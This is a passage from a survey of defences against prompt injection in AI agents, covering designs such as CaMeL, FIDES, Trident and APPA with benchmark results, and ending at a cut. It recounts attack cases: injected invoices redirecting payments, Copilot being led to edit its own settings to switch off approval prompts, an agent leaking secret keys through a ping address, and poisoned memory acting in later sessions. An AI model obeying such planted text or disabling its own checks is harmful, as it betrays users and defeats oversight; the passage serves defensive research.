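Relative integrity permits some attacks that a user would certainly object to. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the plan makes one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the invoice. Dongol considers four versions of the invoice and assumes that the agent obeys each one:

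| Instruction in the invoice | Relative integrity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | holds | The agent makes the planned payment |
| Change the payee to Mallory | holds | An invoice with Mallory in the payee field would lead to the same payment |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | fails | The plan never pays twice |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | fails | The plan never deletes anything |

In the second case, Mallory gets the money. This is allowed under the definition because the attacker could have done the same with a false invoice and no injection. The fault is in the plan, which takes the payee from an email that anyone could have sent. A check in the plan, such as paying only people in the user's contacts, would fix this. If the check works for the reference agent, relative integrity ensures that an injection can't get around it in the real one.

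A fence around the payment tool would stop Mallory, but Bob wouldn't be paid either. Dongol finds the same problem in a banking task from AgentDojo, where a bill tells the agent to pay the attacker as well and a fence blocks both payments. A list of permitted payees lets the honest payment through and blocks the attacker's, but it wouldn't stop an injection from making the agent pay a listed company twice. The theorem doesn't measure this loss of usefulness, because the reference agent works under the same fence. A monitor that refused every request would also pass, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

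Asking the user is another way to let a legitimate action through, but the approval has to cover the exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and her approval lets the agent send its next message, whatever it contains. An injected message carrying private data goes out first and uses up the approval, so Alice's reply is never sent. This can't happen if Alice approves the exact contents of the message.

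Relative integrity also covers only what the agent does, not what an attacker learns from it. EchoLeak passes the test because Copilot sometimes put images in its answers anyway, and a legitimate email could have contained the same image address. It fails the companion test for leaks because, without the injection, the address would not have depended on the user's data.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

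By contrast, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, passed the test for leaks but failed the one for integrity because of a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-53773. Copilot's agent mode asked the user before running commands, but it could edit files in the user's project without asking. One of those files held Copilot's settings, including the option to turn off the approval prompts. Instructions in a source file comment could therefore lead the agent to turn off the prompts and then run a command without approval. The command in the published report only opened a calculator.

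MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record, rates the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. An attacker needed no account on the victim's machine, but the victim had to take some action. CISA's August 2025 assessment, included in the record, lists no known exploitation.

The approval prompts failed because the agent could change the setting that controlled them. The Linux taint value has a similar weakness. In Dongol's terms, the fence has to cover edits to the settings as well as commands, because an ordinary file edit restored the agent's power to run commands. It also has to turn off any automatic approval that was already on. The other fix is to permanently prevent the agent from changing the settings.

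Microsoft's later changes resemble the second fix. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the release notes for the editor in which Copilot runs, describes an agent that must ask before it edits certain sensitive files. Users have to opt in through the chat window before the editor approves any terminal commands automatically. A broader setting automatically approves every kind of action, and the developers had seen people turn it on without thinking hard about the consequences. They added what they called a "deservedly scary-looking warning" and renamed the setting without carrying over old choices, so everybody who wanted it had to turn it on again.

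Users can still turn off the prompts. In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting users choose a permission level for each session, including a preview of "Autopilot", in which agents approve their own actions and keep working until the task is complete. This isn't the same flaw, because the user makes the choice. But if a hostile comment turns up later in an Autopilot session, it doesn't need to switch off the prompts, because the user already has.

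## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A planner that has read a hostile email has to be marked as tainted or restricted for the rest of its session. Several designs avoid this by keeping the email out of the planner's context. A separate model with few or no powers reads it, and the planner works with results whose contents it mostly can't see.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request and can call tools. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

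Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

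Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass the answer to the privileged model.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use the displayed summary to persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

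### CaMeL: a program written before reading

The pattern has another flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then carries out the right steps but sends the document to the attacker. *SPA* observes that this kind of attack doesn't need an instruction, since a false account number in the right place is enough.

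Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted data arrives. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy.

Suppose a user writes, "Pay the invoice in the caterer's latest email." In this invented example, CaMeL's planner might produce:

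```python
email = get_latest_email("caterer")
account = query_quarantined_llm("Find the account number", email)
amount = query_quarantined_llm("Find the amount due", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

An attacker has forged the email, put in their own account number and added a request for the staff list. The staff list is safe because the program has no step that sends it. The attacker's number ends up in `account`, but the interpreter has recorded that `account` came from `email`. If the policy for `pay` requires a trusted account number, the interpreter stops the payment or prompts the user.

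The same policy would also block payment of a genuine invoice, because that account number comes from an email too. A better program would replace the second line with `account = lookup_supplier("caterer")`, which takes the number from the company's records. The money can then go only to the real caterer, though the amount still comes from the email and needs an upper limit.

Someone has to write these rules for every tool and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues count this among CaMeL's main limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he has trouble thinking through such policies.

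### FIDES variables: revealing a value and accepting its mark

The full version of FIDES also stores untrusted results in variables, but its planner chooses each step as it goes and can look inside a variable, though doing so makes the context's label more restrictive. Costa and colleagues hide a piece of data only if showing it would have this effect. For example, an email's sender might stay visible while a variable name replaces the body.

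Here is the same invoice in FIDES, again with invented names:

| Planner's step | What the planner sees | Integrity of its context |
|---|---|---|
| Read the caterer's email | the sender, and `#body` in place of the text | trusted |
| Have the quarantined model answer yes or no: is there an invoice in `#body`? | `#answer` | trusted |
| Reveal `#answer` | "yes" | untrusted, one bit |
| Look up the caterer in the supplier records | the account number | untrusted, one bit |
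| Have the quarantined model find the amount in `#body` | `#amount` | untrusted, one bit |
| Pay `#amount` to that account | whether the payment went through | untrusted, one bit |

The planner could instead have revealed `#body`. It would then have read the whole email, including the attacker's instructions, and taken on the email's label, so FIDES would have refused the payment.

The "one bit" in the table comes from extending the label to also record the type of answer the planner has seen. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a list carries a few, and free text has no limit. A policy can let a payment depend on one untrusted bit because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into a "yes". This is a form of endorsement. The payment amount needs its own exception, because a policy that requires every argument to be trusted would still refuse the call. Costa and colleagues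 suggest a similar exception for messages, which requires a trusted recipient but not trusted text.

The tests did not include enforced answer types because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them, so there is little evidence for this part of the design.

### What AgentDojo showed in 2025 and what it shows now

Costa and colleagues (2025) tested how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The "basic planner" reads every result directly.

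| Tasks | Basic planner, no policy checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Travel is the exception because the policy lets many travel tools run in an untrusted context. The policy therefore did not hurt the basic planner there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

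With the checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still choose to look inside variables that held hostile text. After Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, no attacks succeeded against a version that could never look inside its variables. That version completed only 38% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the group.

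Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other researchers later tested CaMeL for *Trident* (2026), a newer design, and no attack succeeded. However, CaMeL completed only 42% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 83% and 87% for an agent with no defence.

AgentDojo's attacks are much less informative with newer models. They succeeded in 34% of runs against an undefended agent with GPT-4.1 but in none of 909 runs with Sonnet 4.5. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack tasks without any policy. When no attack succeeds against a defended agent, the model may therefore have resisted them all without the defence's help. The benchmark is still useful for measuring how much of the agent's work a defence prevents.

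These results don't mean that the models are safe. On *Trident*'s own benchmark, which hides the injection inside text that the agent has to read for its task, 13% of the attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5. *Language-Based Agent Control* tests the worst case more directly by forcing any model that encounters an injection to carry it out. Up to 42% of those attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them.

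### Subagents that keep their tools

*Language-Based Agent Control* also questions whether the model that reads untrusted text has to give up all its tools. In its system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing short Haskell programs. Haskell's type checker checks each program before it runs and rejects any that use a forbidden operation.

One of these programs can start a *subagent*, another model call with its own task. The subagent has its own LIO label, which drops as it reads untrusted data, and each tool checks that label. The parent receives the result sealed, so the parent's label doesn't change. LOMAC treated `fetch` much the same way, demoting it while the shell that had started it kept its high integrity level.

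For example, a subagent might read web pages, look up facts and draft a message. The parent would then pass the sealed draft to a sending tool, which would check the recipient and the draft's label. Under Willison's pattern, the quarantined model could not have looked up the facts.

With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17, so most of the lost work in both systems comes from the policies rather than from how they divide up the models. ELBA takes about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it queries the model again as new data arrives.

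### Trident: a budget for what the planner learns

FIDES's types limit how much a single answer can carry. *Trident* adds up the answers over a whole task. Its planner never sees untrusted free text, but it can ask a quarantined model questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. A monitor charges each answer to an *influence budget*:

cost in bits = log₂(number of possible answers)

In *Trident*'s example, Jane forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and some requests, and the user tells the agent to deal with it. The planner checks whether the email contains an invoice, which uses one bit, and which of three suppliers on file sent it, which uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The total is about 2.58 bits because there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs of answers. The amount and a drafted reply stay sealed and use no bits. If hidden data could have affected whether a step succeeded, learning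 the outcome uses one bit from a separate *feedback budget*.

With an influence budget of β bits and a feedback budget of σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. This holds when the trusted inputs, user decisions and models' random choices are fixed. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the agent's course. *Trident* proves this bound and checks the proof with the proof checker Lean.

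A budget also changes in only one direction, because the monitor never restores what it has deducted. But it runs down gradually, whereas one untrusted message is enough to change a two-value label.

The bound limits how many choices an attacker has, but not how much harm one choice can do. A total budget of 24 bits allows about 17 million courses of action, and the median run on *Trident*'s benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of influence alone. Even one bit is dangerous if it lets the attacker choose between a harmless action and a harmful one that the policy permits.

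The policy therefore provides much of the protection. A third model writes it from the user's request and the administrator's rules before the agent reads the email. In the example, it permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account listed in a supplier's record. The email can influence which of the three suppliers gets paid, but it can't supply an account number. Any action outside the policy needs the user's approval, and the administrator's rules limit what the user can approve.

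#### Tests on tasks that need replanning

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. *Trident*'s developers built a benchmark called ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted text. These are the results under attack with GPT-4.1, if the user approves every request:

| Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
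|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20% | 68% |
| CaMeL | 10% | 0% |
| FIDES, without approvals | 5% | 0.1% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 37% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 54% | 4.1% |

When the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on Trident succeeded with any of the four models tested. Trident asked for approval about once per run. The budgets were set too high to run out in these tests, so the security came from the policies, the user's decisions and hiding untrusted text from the planner.

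ReplanInject favours designs that can replan, because its developers built it to test that ability. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, Trident completed 64% of tasks under attack and CaMeL completed 46%, a smaller gap than on ReplanInject. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75% of ReplanInject tasks, while Trident completed 64%. But in 90% of those FIDES runs, the planner read free text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user could stop an injection from causing a harmful action. Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with less than $0.05 for the undefended agent.

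### Masking what strangers write on a screen

A computer-use agent works from screenshots, and one screenshot can show both a shop's own buttons and a stranger's review. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner write the whole plan, including branches for what it might find, before it sees the screen.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the planner view a web page but masks everything the site's owner can't vouch for. The planner sees a placeholder such as "user comment" and can query a quarantined model about the hidden text. The answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten test websites, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably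 because the planner had less clutter to process. No attacks succeeded in a separate test.

In those tests, every part of each website already had a correct label. On real sites, someone would have to add the labels, though Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 rules were enough for sites such as Reddit and Booking.com. They also had a model infer labels from a page's structure and reported that these closely matched human labels.

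In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) got much worse results from that automatic method, which left 37–44% of the untrusted free text uncovered. Part of the difference may be that they count as untrusted anything that someone other than the site's operator can change. Their own system, SA-CUA, starts with the whole screen covered and reveals only what its rules identify as safe. It exposed no untrusted free text in their tests, but it also hid 56–77% of the trusted items. Hiding trusted items is the safer kind of error, because a missing rule makes the agent somewhat less useful without helping an attacker.

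SA-CUA can also endorse a value without asking the user. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends `termcolor`. The system first gets the expected name from a source the post can't influence, such as information the planner already had, and ordinary code then compares it with the name in the post. A hostile post can make the comparison fail, but it can't get a different name accepted.

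With Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86% of tasks that had injections in their content, while the computer-use version of CaMeL completed 19%. No attack succeeded against either. On 36 ordinary computer tasks without attacks, SA-CUA completed fewer than an unprotected agent (31% versus 58%), partly because some tasks depend on information that no independent source can confirm.

### When the text is the task

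If a user says "do what Jane's email says", the planner can't plan the task without reading the email. *Trident* argues that no policy can always separate the user's intent from an attacker's in such a request. On its three tasks of this kind, 14–28% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything. SA-CUA sends these requests back and asks the user to be more specific.

In many ordinary requests, a smaller part of the decision depends on the text. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets some condition, when the only information about that condition is in the seller's description. CaMeL handles such cases badly, completing only 116 tasks in 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1. In another 574 runs, it refused a call because the call depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from an attacker. Trident does better, but under attack it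 still completes only 22–41% of tasks in which the choice of actions depends on the text.

A plan with branches has a related weakness that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls *branch steering*. A fake button or a false answer leads the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Every step is part of the plan, so a check that looks only for unplanned steps won't detect the attack. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, which also restricts how the agent chooses a branch and what values it may use in its actions.

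### False data without an instruction

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which an agent mistakes a stranger's text for a trusted fact, such as who wrote a comment or what a tool returned earlier. The agent keeps working on the user's task but with false information. They showed that these attacks work on several widely used browsing and coding agents, and they reported the flaws to the developers before submitting the paper.

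In AgentDojo tests with GPT-5.2, injected instructions almost never worked against an undefended agent, while false data worked about half the time. A detector trained to find injected instructions caught none of the false data. The dual-model design cut the success rate of false data to about a quarter. The quarantined model still extracted wrong values, and the planner used them without seeing them.

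CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, was the only defence that stopped every attack, but it completed little more than a third of the tasks. Its normal mode let nearly a quarter of the attacks through because a bug dropped a value's label when the quarantined model extracted it. Firefox had a similar gap when it copied canvas images. Keeping the label on an untrusted value matters most when the quarantined model outputs it.

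Asking the user for approval helped little in these attacks. The coding agents asked before running a command, but their explanation relied on the same false data, so the command looked reasonable. Trident's approval screen shows the integrity label of every value in the call. The monitor assigns those labels, so a misled planner can't change them.

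## APPA: continuing work after untrusted data has been read

Hiding untrusted text from the planner works only until a task requires the agent to read that text. If the agent's trust label can only fall, reading one web page may then leave the agent unable to finish the task, much as LOMAC left processes unable to continue their work after they had read a low-integrity file. *APPA* (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra; Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that never raises the label. When an action is blocked, the monitor looks for another permitted way to carry it out. Kravchenko's contact address is at the company Archestra.

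### Why further reading cannot help

APPA gives each conversation a label (R, t). R is the set of people who may read what the conversation contains, and t is a level on a trust scale, such as "suspicious" or "trusted". When the agent reads something with the label (R′, t′), the monitor combines the two:

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Suppose a trusted conversation may be shared with Ann, Bob and an outside client. The agent reads a personnel file that only Ann and Bob may see, so the conversation can no longer be shared with the client. The agent then reads a public web page, and the trust level falls to "suspicious". The conversation's label is now ({Ann, Bob}, suspicious).

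As in FIDES, later reading can't undo either change. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no sequence of reads can clear a block caused by a low trust level or a missing reader. The label can fall only a limited number of times, because each fall removes at least one reader or one level of trust. With three people and two trust levels, the limit is four.

### Checking a call before it runs

Before running a tool, APPA works out what the label would be after the call and checks the call against that label. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. One tool in the tests, `share_legal_packet`, reads a confidential ledger and emails it. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow the call because the conversation contains nothing confidential yet, and the email would be sent before the label changed. APPA adds the ledger's label before checking, so it refuses the call.

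APPA checks again when the tool returns, before the model receives the result, because a tool may return something its developer didn't declare.

If a permitted call would lower the label, the agent must explicitly accept the lower label before the call runs. An agent that needs to read a customer record and post publicly therefore learns beforehand that reading the record will prevent the post, a warning that LOMAC did not give its processes.

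### Ways past a refusal

When APPA refuses a call, it lists the open routes. The developer must register in advance the parts these routes rely on, so a hijacked model can't invent a new route.

| Route | What happens | Effect on the main conversation's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | An outside authority approves one exact call | none |
| Transformation | A trusted program makes a cleaned copy of the data | only the copy's label counts |
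| Cast | A trusted program assigns a label to unlabelled data | stays the same or falls |
| Branch | A temporary copy of the conversation reads the data | none, unless a returned value lowers it |

A *ruling* covers the call exactly as the monitor has written it out, including the recipient and text, and expires with that call. This prevents the failure in Dongol's example, where an injected message used up Alice's approval for her own reply. The authority that issues a ruling can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and the developer limits what it may approve. The label stays low, so the next blocked call needs its own ruling.

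A *transformation* might extract the name of a new employee's onboarding buddy from a confidential personnel file and remove everything else. The agent can then email the name without having read the file. This is a form of declassification, and it relies on the program removing everything it should. It also has to happen before the model reads the original, because a label can't be raised again once it has fallen.

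*Casts* handle output from tools that nobody has labelled. FIDES treats such output as untrusted and public by default, which could let a password file leak. APPA instead records the label as unknown until a call depends on it. A cast then assigns a label no more permissive than a ceiling set by the developer. If no cast applies, APPA refuses the call. The ceiling limits how permissive a wrong label can be, but if it allows "public" and the cast wrongly labels the password file public, the passwords can still leak.

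Some refusals depend on which actions have been completed, rather than on labels. For example, a company may require a clearance note before anyone sends contract terms to a client, and the agent can meet that requirement by writing the note. Another rule may allow only one release announcement. Because APPA's log of completed actions only grows, nothing the agent does after the first announcement can make a second one permissible. Only an authority with a specific power to waive the rule can allow it.

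#### Branches

A *branch* starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label, so secrets the agent has already read stay protected. When the branch reads a hostile page, only the branch's label falls. A branch can call tools, subject to the same checks, unlike a quarantined model without tools. Deleting the branch afterwards doesn't undo what its tool calls did, such as sending an email.

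If the branch returns free text, the text's label lowers the main conversation's label as usual. To avoid that, the main agent specifies a form before the branch reads anything. The form may contain yes-or-no answers, numbers within limits and choices from fixed lists. APPA checks the completed form and discards the rest of the branch.

### A support ticket with a false severity

Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that reads a public issue tracker and updates internal databases. Reading the tracker directly would make the conversation suspicious and block the database updates. Instead, the agent opens a branch and asks for a ticket number, a severity and the affected component.

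Suppose the issue reports that nobody can log in, but its author has added hidden instructions to wipe the database and file the problem as a minor billing question. The branch tries to do both. APPA refuses the database command because it now treats the branch as suspicious. The branch then returns ticket 2031, severity "low" and component "billing". Every value is allowed, so the form passes, and a serious fault goes to the wrong team with low priority.

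The form limits how much an attacker can communicate, but it doesn't guarantee that the values are true. If there are 10,000 possible ticket numbers, four severities and eight components, the attacker can choose among 320,000 answers, or about 18 bits by *Trident*'s measure. If the agent already knows the ticket number, it can leave that field out, which cuts the choice to 32 answers, or 5 bits.

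By default, the returned values remain untrusted. The example works only because the developer decided, before anyone had seen the page, to trust every answer the form allows. That is reasonable only if the company can tolerate the worst combination of answers. In one set of tests, the policy let the agent file emails only as "normal" or "spam". The contents of an email therefore could not get it filed as "important", but emails that were important couldn't get that label either.

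Later the support agent tries to issue a refund, which needs a manager's approval. APPA blocks the call and reports that the approval is missing. The manager approves that refund, and the agent issues it. A second refund would need a separate approval.

### Results with three models

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. APPA's protections were on in 1,320 of them, and no attack succeeded in those. The other episodes tested FIDES or agents with weaker or no protection. In half the episodes, an extra prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in the data.

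The tasks came from two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench is an existing set of 24 tasks based on a published list of security risks for agents. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the other, Bench-Corp, which has 20 multi-step company tasks. The ranges below cover all three models with both prompts:

| Benchmark | APPA: tasks completed | APPA: successful attacks | FIDES: tasks completed | FIDES: successful attacks |
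|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 64.2–76.7% | 0 of 720 | 24.2–74.2% | 0–30.8% |
| Bench-Corp | 87–91% | 0 of 600 | 36–46% | 26–35% |

On Bench-Corp, the protections reduced useful work only slightly. With enforcement off, the same agents completed 88–93% of the tasks, but 30–38% of the attacks succeeded.

Much of this comes from the ways APPA lets an agent continue after a refusal. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks. It completed 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without remedy plans, which let the agent carry out the routes listed after a refusal. No attacks succeeded in either reduced version, so these features helped the agent complete more tasks but did not make it safer.

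No attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the episodes repeat 44 tasks. With 1,320 independent trials, a true success rate above about 0.2% would be unlikely. If each task counts as only one trial, the rate could be as high as 7%.

#### The comparison with FIDES

Kravchenko and colleagues warn that they tested only two configurations of FIDES, which they set up themselves in Microsoft's Agent Framework. The FIDES policies on Bench-Corp left out several rules that the tasks tested, such as sending something only once or completing a required step first. An agent that broke one of these rules could therefore count as successfully attacked even though FIDES wasn't configured to enforce it. The gap on Bench-Corp is clearer evidence for the value of a richer policy than for any weakness in FIDES's labels.

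The results on AgentThreatBench are more mixed. With DeepSeek and the ordinary prompt, one FIDES configuration completed 72.5% of the tasks and APPA completed 64.2%. The whole difference came from the poisoned-memory tasks, where that FIDES configuration did not check data passing from memory to the user. Under the prompt that encouraged obedience, the same gap let 103 of 150 memory attacks through. Some of APPA's failures on the memory tasks were also scoring artefacts, because three tasks required an exact phrase that correct answers often lacked.

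The APPA evaluation leaves out AgentDojo, partly because that benchmark's attacks are too weak for newer models. Its tasks also tend to end after a single action, so they can't show whether an agent can keep working after reading untrusted data.

### Marking only what influenced the answer

Like FIDES, APPA assumes that everything in a conversation influences everything the model writes. Labels can therefore accumulate until they stop being useful, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. Costa and colleagues mention the alternative of passing on a label only if the labeled data affected the output.

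Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed an early version. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City, and a search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one that gives about 8 million. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers using both pages.
2. The program measures how likely the model would be to give that answer with only the trusted page.
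3. If the answer is nearly as likely, the model answers again from the trusted page alone.
4. The program returns the second answer and labels it trusted.

Because the model answers again, a wrong estimate in the second step can't produce a false label, but it can make the answer worse. In tests on news articles with the smaller of two Llama 2 models, the method relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had dropped an article that the answer needed. In another test, the larger model identified the right set of documents 13% of the time when asked which ones it had used, compared with 86% for the method.

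Newer methods try to measure influence without producing a second answer. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much a small change to a passage would shift the model's output, so that a policy can ignore passages with little effect. *Sightline* reports that such measures can miss strong influence because their signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to its chosen word. If an email makes the model 99.9% sure it should pay, that factor is 0.001, and the email may appear to have almost no influence.

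*Sightline*'s own method looks at which parts of the input the model attended to, and learns from annotated examples which attention patterns indicate real use. In a test on 120 tool-calling steps from an agent under attack, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed about 4% of the real influences. None of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got past a policy based on the remaining labels.

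These misses are more dangerous than those in Siddiqui and colleagues' method because *Sightline* keeps the original output. If it misses an untrusted email, the email's influence remains in text that now counts as trusted. Its error rate is also an average over cases similar to those used to set it, and an attacker can look for cases that differ from them.

### Planning around refusals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps FIDES's labels but changes how the agent plans. Its agent, Prudentia, has access to the label on its context and each tool's policy. Before it opens a variable that contains untrusted text, it must explain why it needs the text and list the tools it plans to use afterwards.

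When Prudentia needs to read untrusted text, it can open the text and let its context become untrusted, or ask the user to endorse the text and keep the context trusted. In one test, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. Nothing after that needed a trusted context, so Prudentia opened the text without asking. If an email lists ten things to do, the agent would need approval for each action once its context became untrusted, so endorsing the email replaces ten requests with one.

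With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about 7 human decisions across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 41. Prudentia completed 73% of the tasks with no human involvement, compared with 57% for FIDES. But with GPT-4o, an older model, Prudentia needed about 24 decisions and FIDES only about 8. Prudentia seems to depend on a model that plans well. It also cost more, at 4 to 6 cents per task with GPT-4o compared with 2 to 3 cents for FIDES.

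An endorsement covers much more than an APPA ruling. Suppose the to-do email has an eleventh item in tiny print telling the agent to forward the user's payslips to a stranger. If the user has to approve each action, the eleventh request shows the payslips and the recipient. But if the user endorses the email without noticing that item, the email's instructions count as trusted and the agent may forward the payslips without asking again.

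Kolluri and colleagues decided against a matching option for declassification, because whether private data may be released depends heavily on the situation. The user can endorse an email once but still has to approve each release of private data that the policy doesn't already allow.

### Whether people read what they approve

Like FIDES's approval requests, rulings and endorsements fail if people grant them without reading them. The tests of these designs don't show how serious this problem is. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would spot and stop harmful actions, and Kravchenko and colleagues left approval fatigue to future work.

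As described in the previous section, *Trident* simulated the worst case, a user who approves everything. Some attacks got through, but most of the protection remained because Trident and FIDES also keep much of the hostile text away from the planner. An agent that relies on approvals alone would lose all of its protection with such a user.

Asking for approval less often helps only if the developer chooses well which actions can skip it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for approval before running many commands but not before running `ping`. This command normally tests whether another computer is reachable. Hidden instructions made the agent put secret keys into the address it pinged, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

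The request can also be more informative, as in Microsoft's example policy for posting in a chat channel. The agent posts without asking if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the message. Otherwise, the request lists the members who would see the message without having permission to read it. The program builds this list from the labels and the channel's membership, so a misled model can't change it. However, the example identifies people by long ID numbers, which few users would recognise.

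A separate model can take over some of the decisions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders talk an agent into revealing private information. In one attack, the outsider shares a document and asks the agent to fill in its section, so the agent treats the request as ordinary teamwork. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. When FlowSeal needs a judgement about meaning, it gives a separate model only the protected records and the proposed text, so the outsider's persuasion never reaches that model. Leaks in this attack fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The paper didn't test prompt injection.

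A model doesn't get tired of approving requests, but it can still make mistakes. APPA allows a model to act as the authority for rulings, and the developer can limit its rulings to certain cases, such as messages whose recipients all work for the company. A wrong ruling could then expose a confidential file to the wrong colleague, but not to an outsider.

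## Agent memory and files that outlast a session

The labels in FIDES and APPA cover a single conversation, but many agents carry information over to the next one. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that read instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` to guide each session, and others that keep notes and past interactions in memory. If an agent writes to an instruction file or its memory after reading hostile text, that text can influence a later session that never opens the original source.

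### Where the mark gets lost

*SPA* gives an example that runs over two days. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. Suppose the agent has a session label like FIDES's and saves its notes in an ordinary file:

| Step | Session label | Label on the saved note |
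|---|---|---|
| Monday: the session begins | trusted | no note yet |
| The agent reads the invoice | untrusted | no note yet |
| The agent saves "Acme's account number is 4471" | untrusted | none |
| Tuesday: a new session loads the note | trusted | none |
| The agent pays account 4471 | trusted | none |

The monitor would have refused the payment if the user had asked for it on Monday, when the session's context was marked untrusted. The agent's saved note loses that mark because the file has no place for it. The only remaining record that the context was untrusted disappears when Monday's session ends, as a Linux machine's taint flags do at a restart.

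In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often malicious content planted in an agent's memory leads to harm in a later session. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. The content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. In 50.3% of cases, the agent recalled it during an ordinary task in a later session, acted on it and caused the intended harm. The rate of harm ranged from 34% to 65% across the combinations.

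Confidentiality labels can be lost in the same way. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a private budget in one session and later, through its memory, reveals it to a different user. They conclude that labels have to persist across sessions.

### Marking whatever an exposed agent writes

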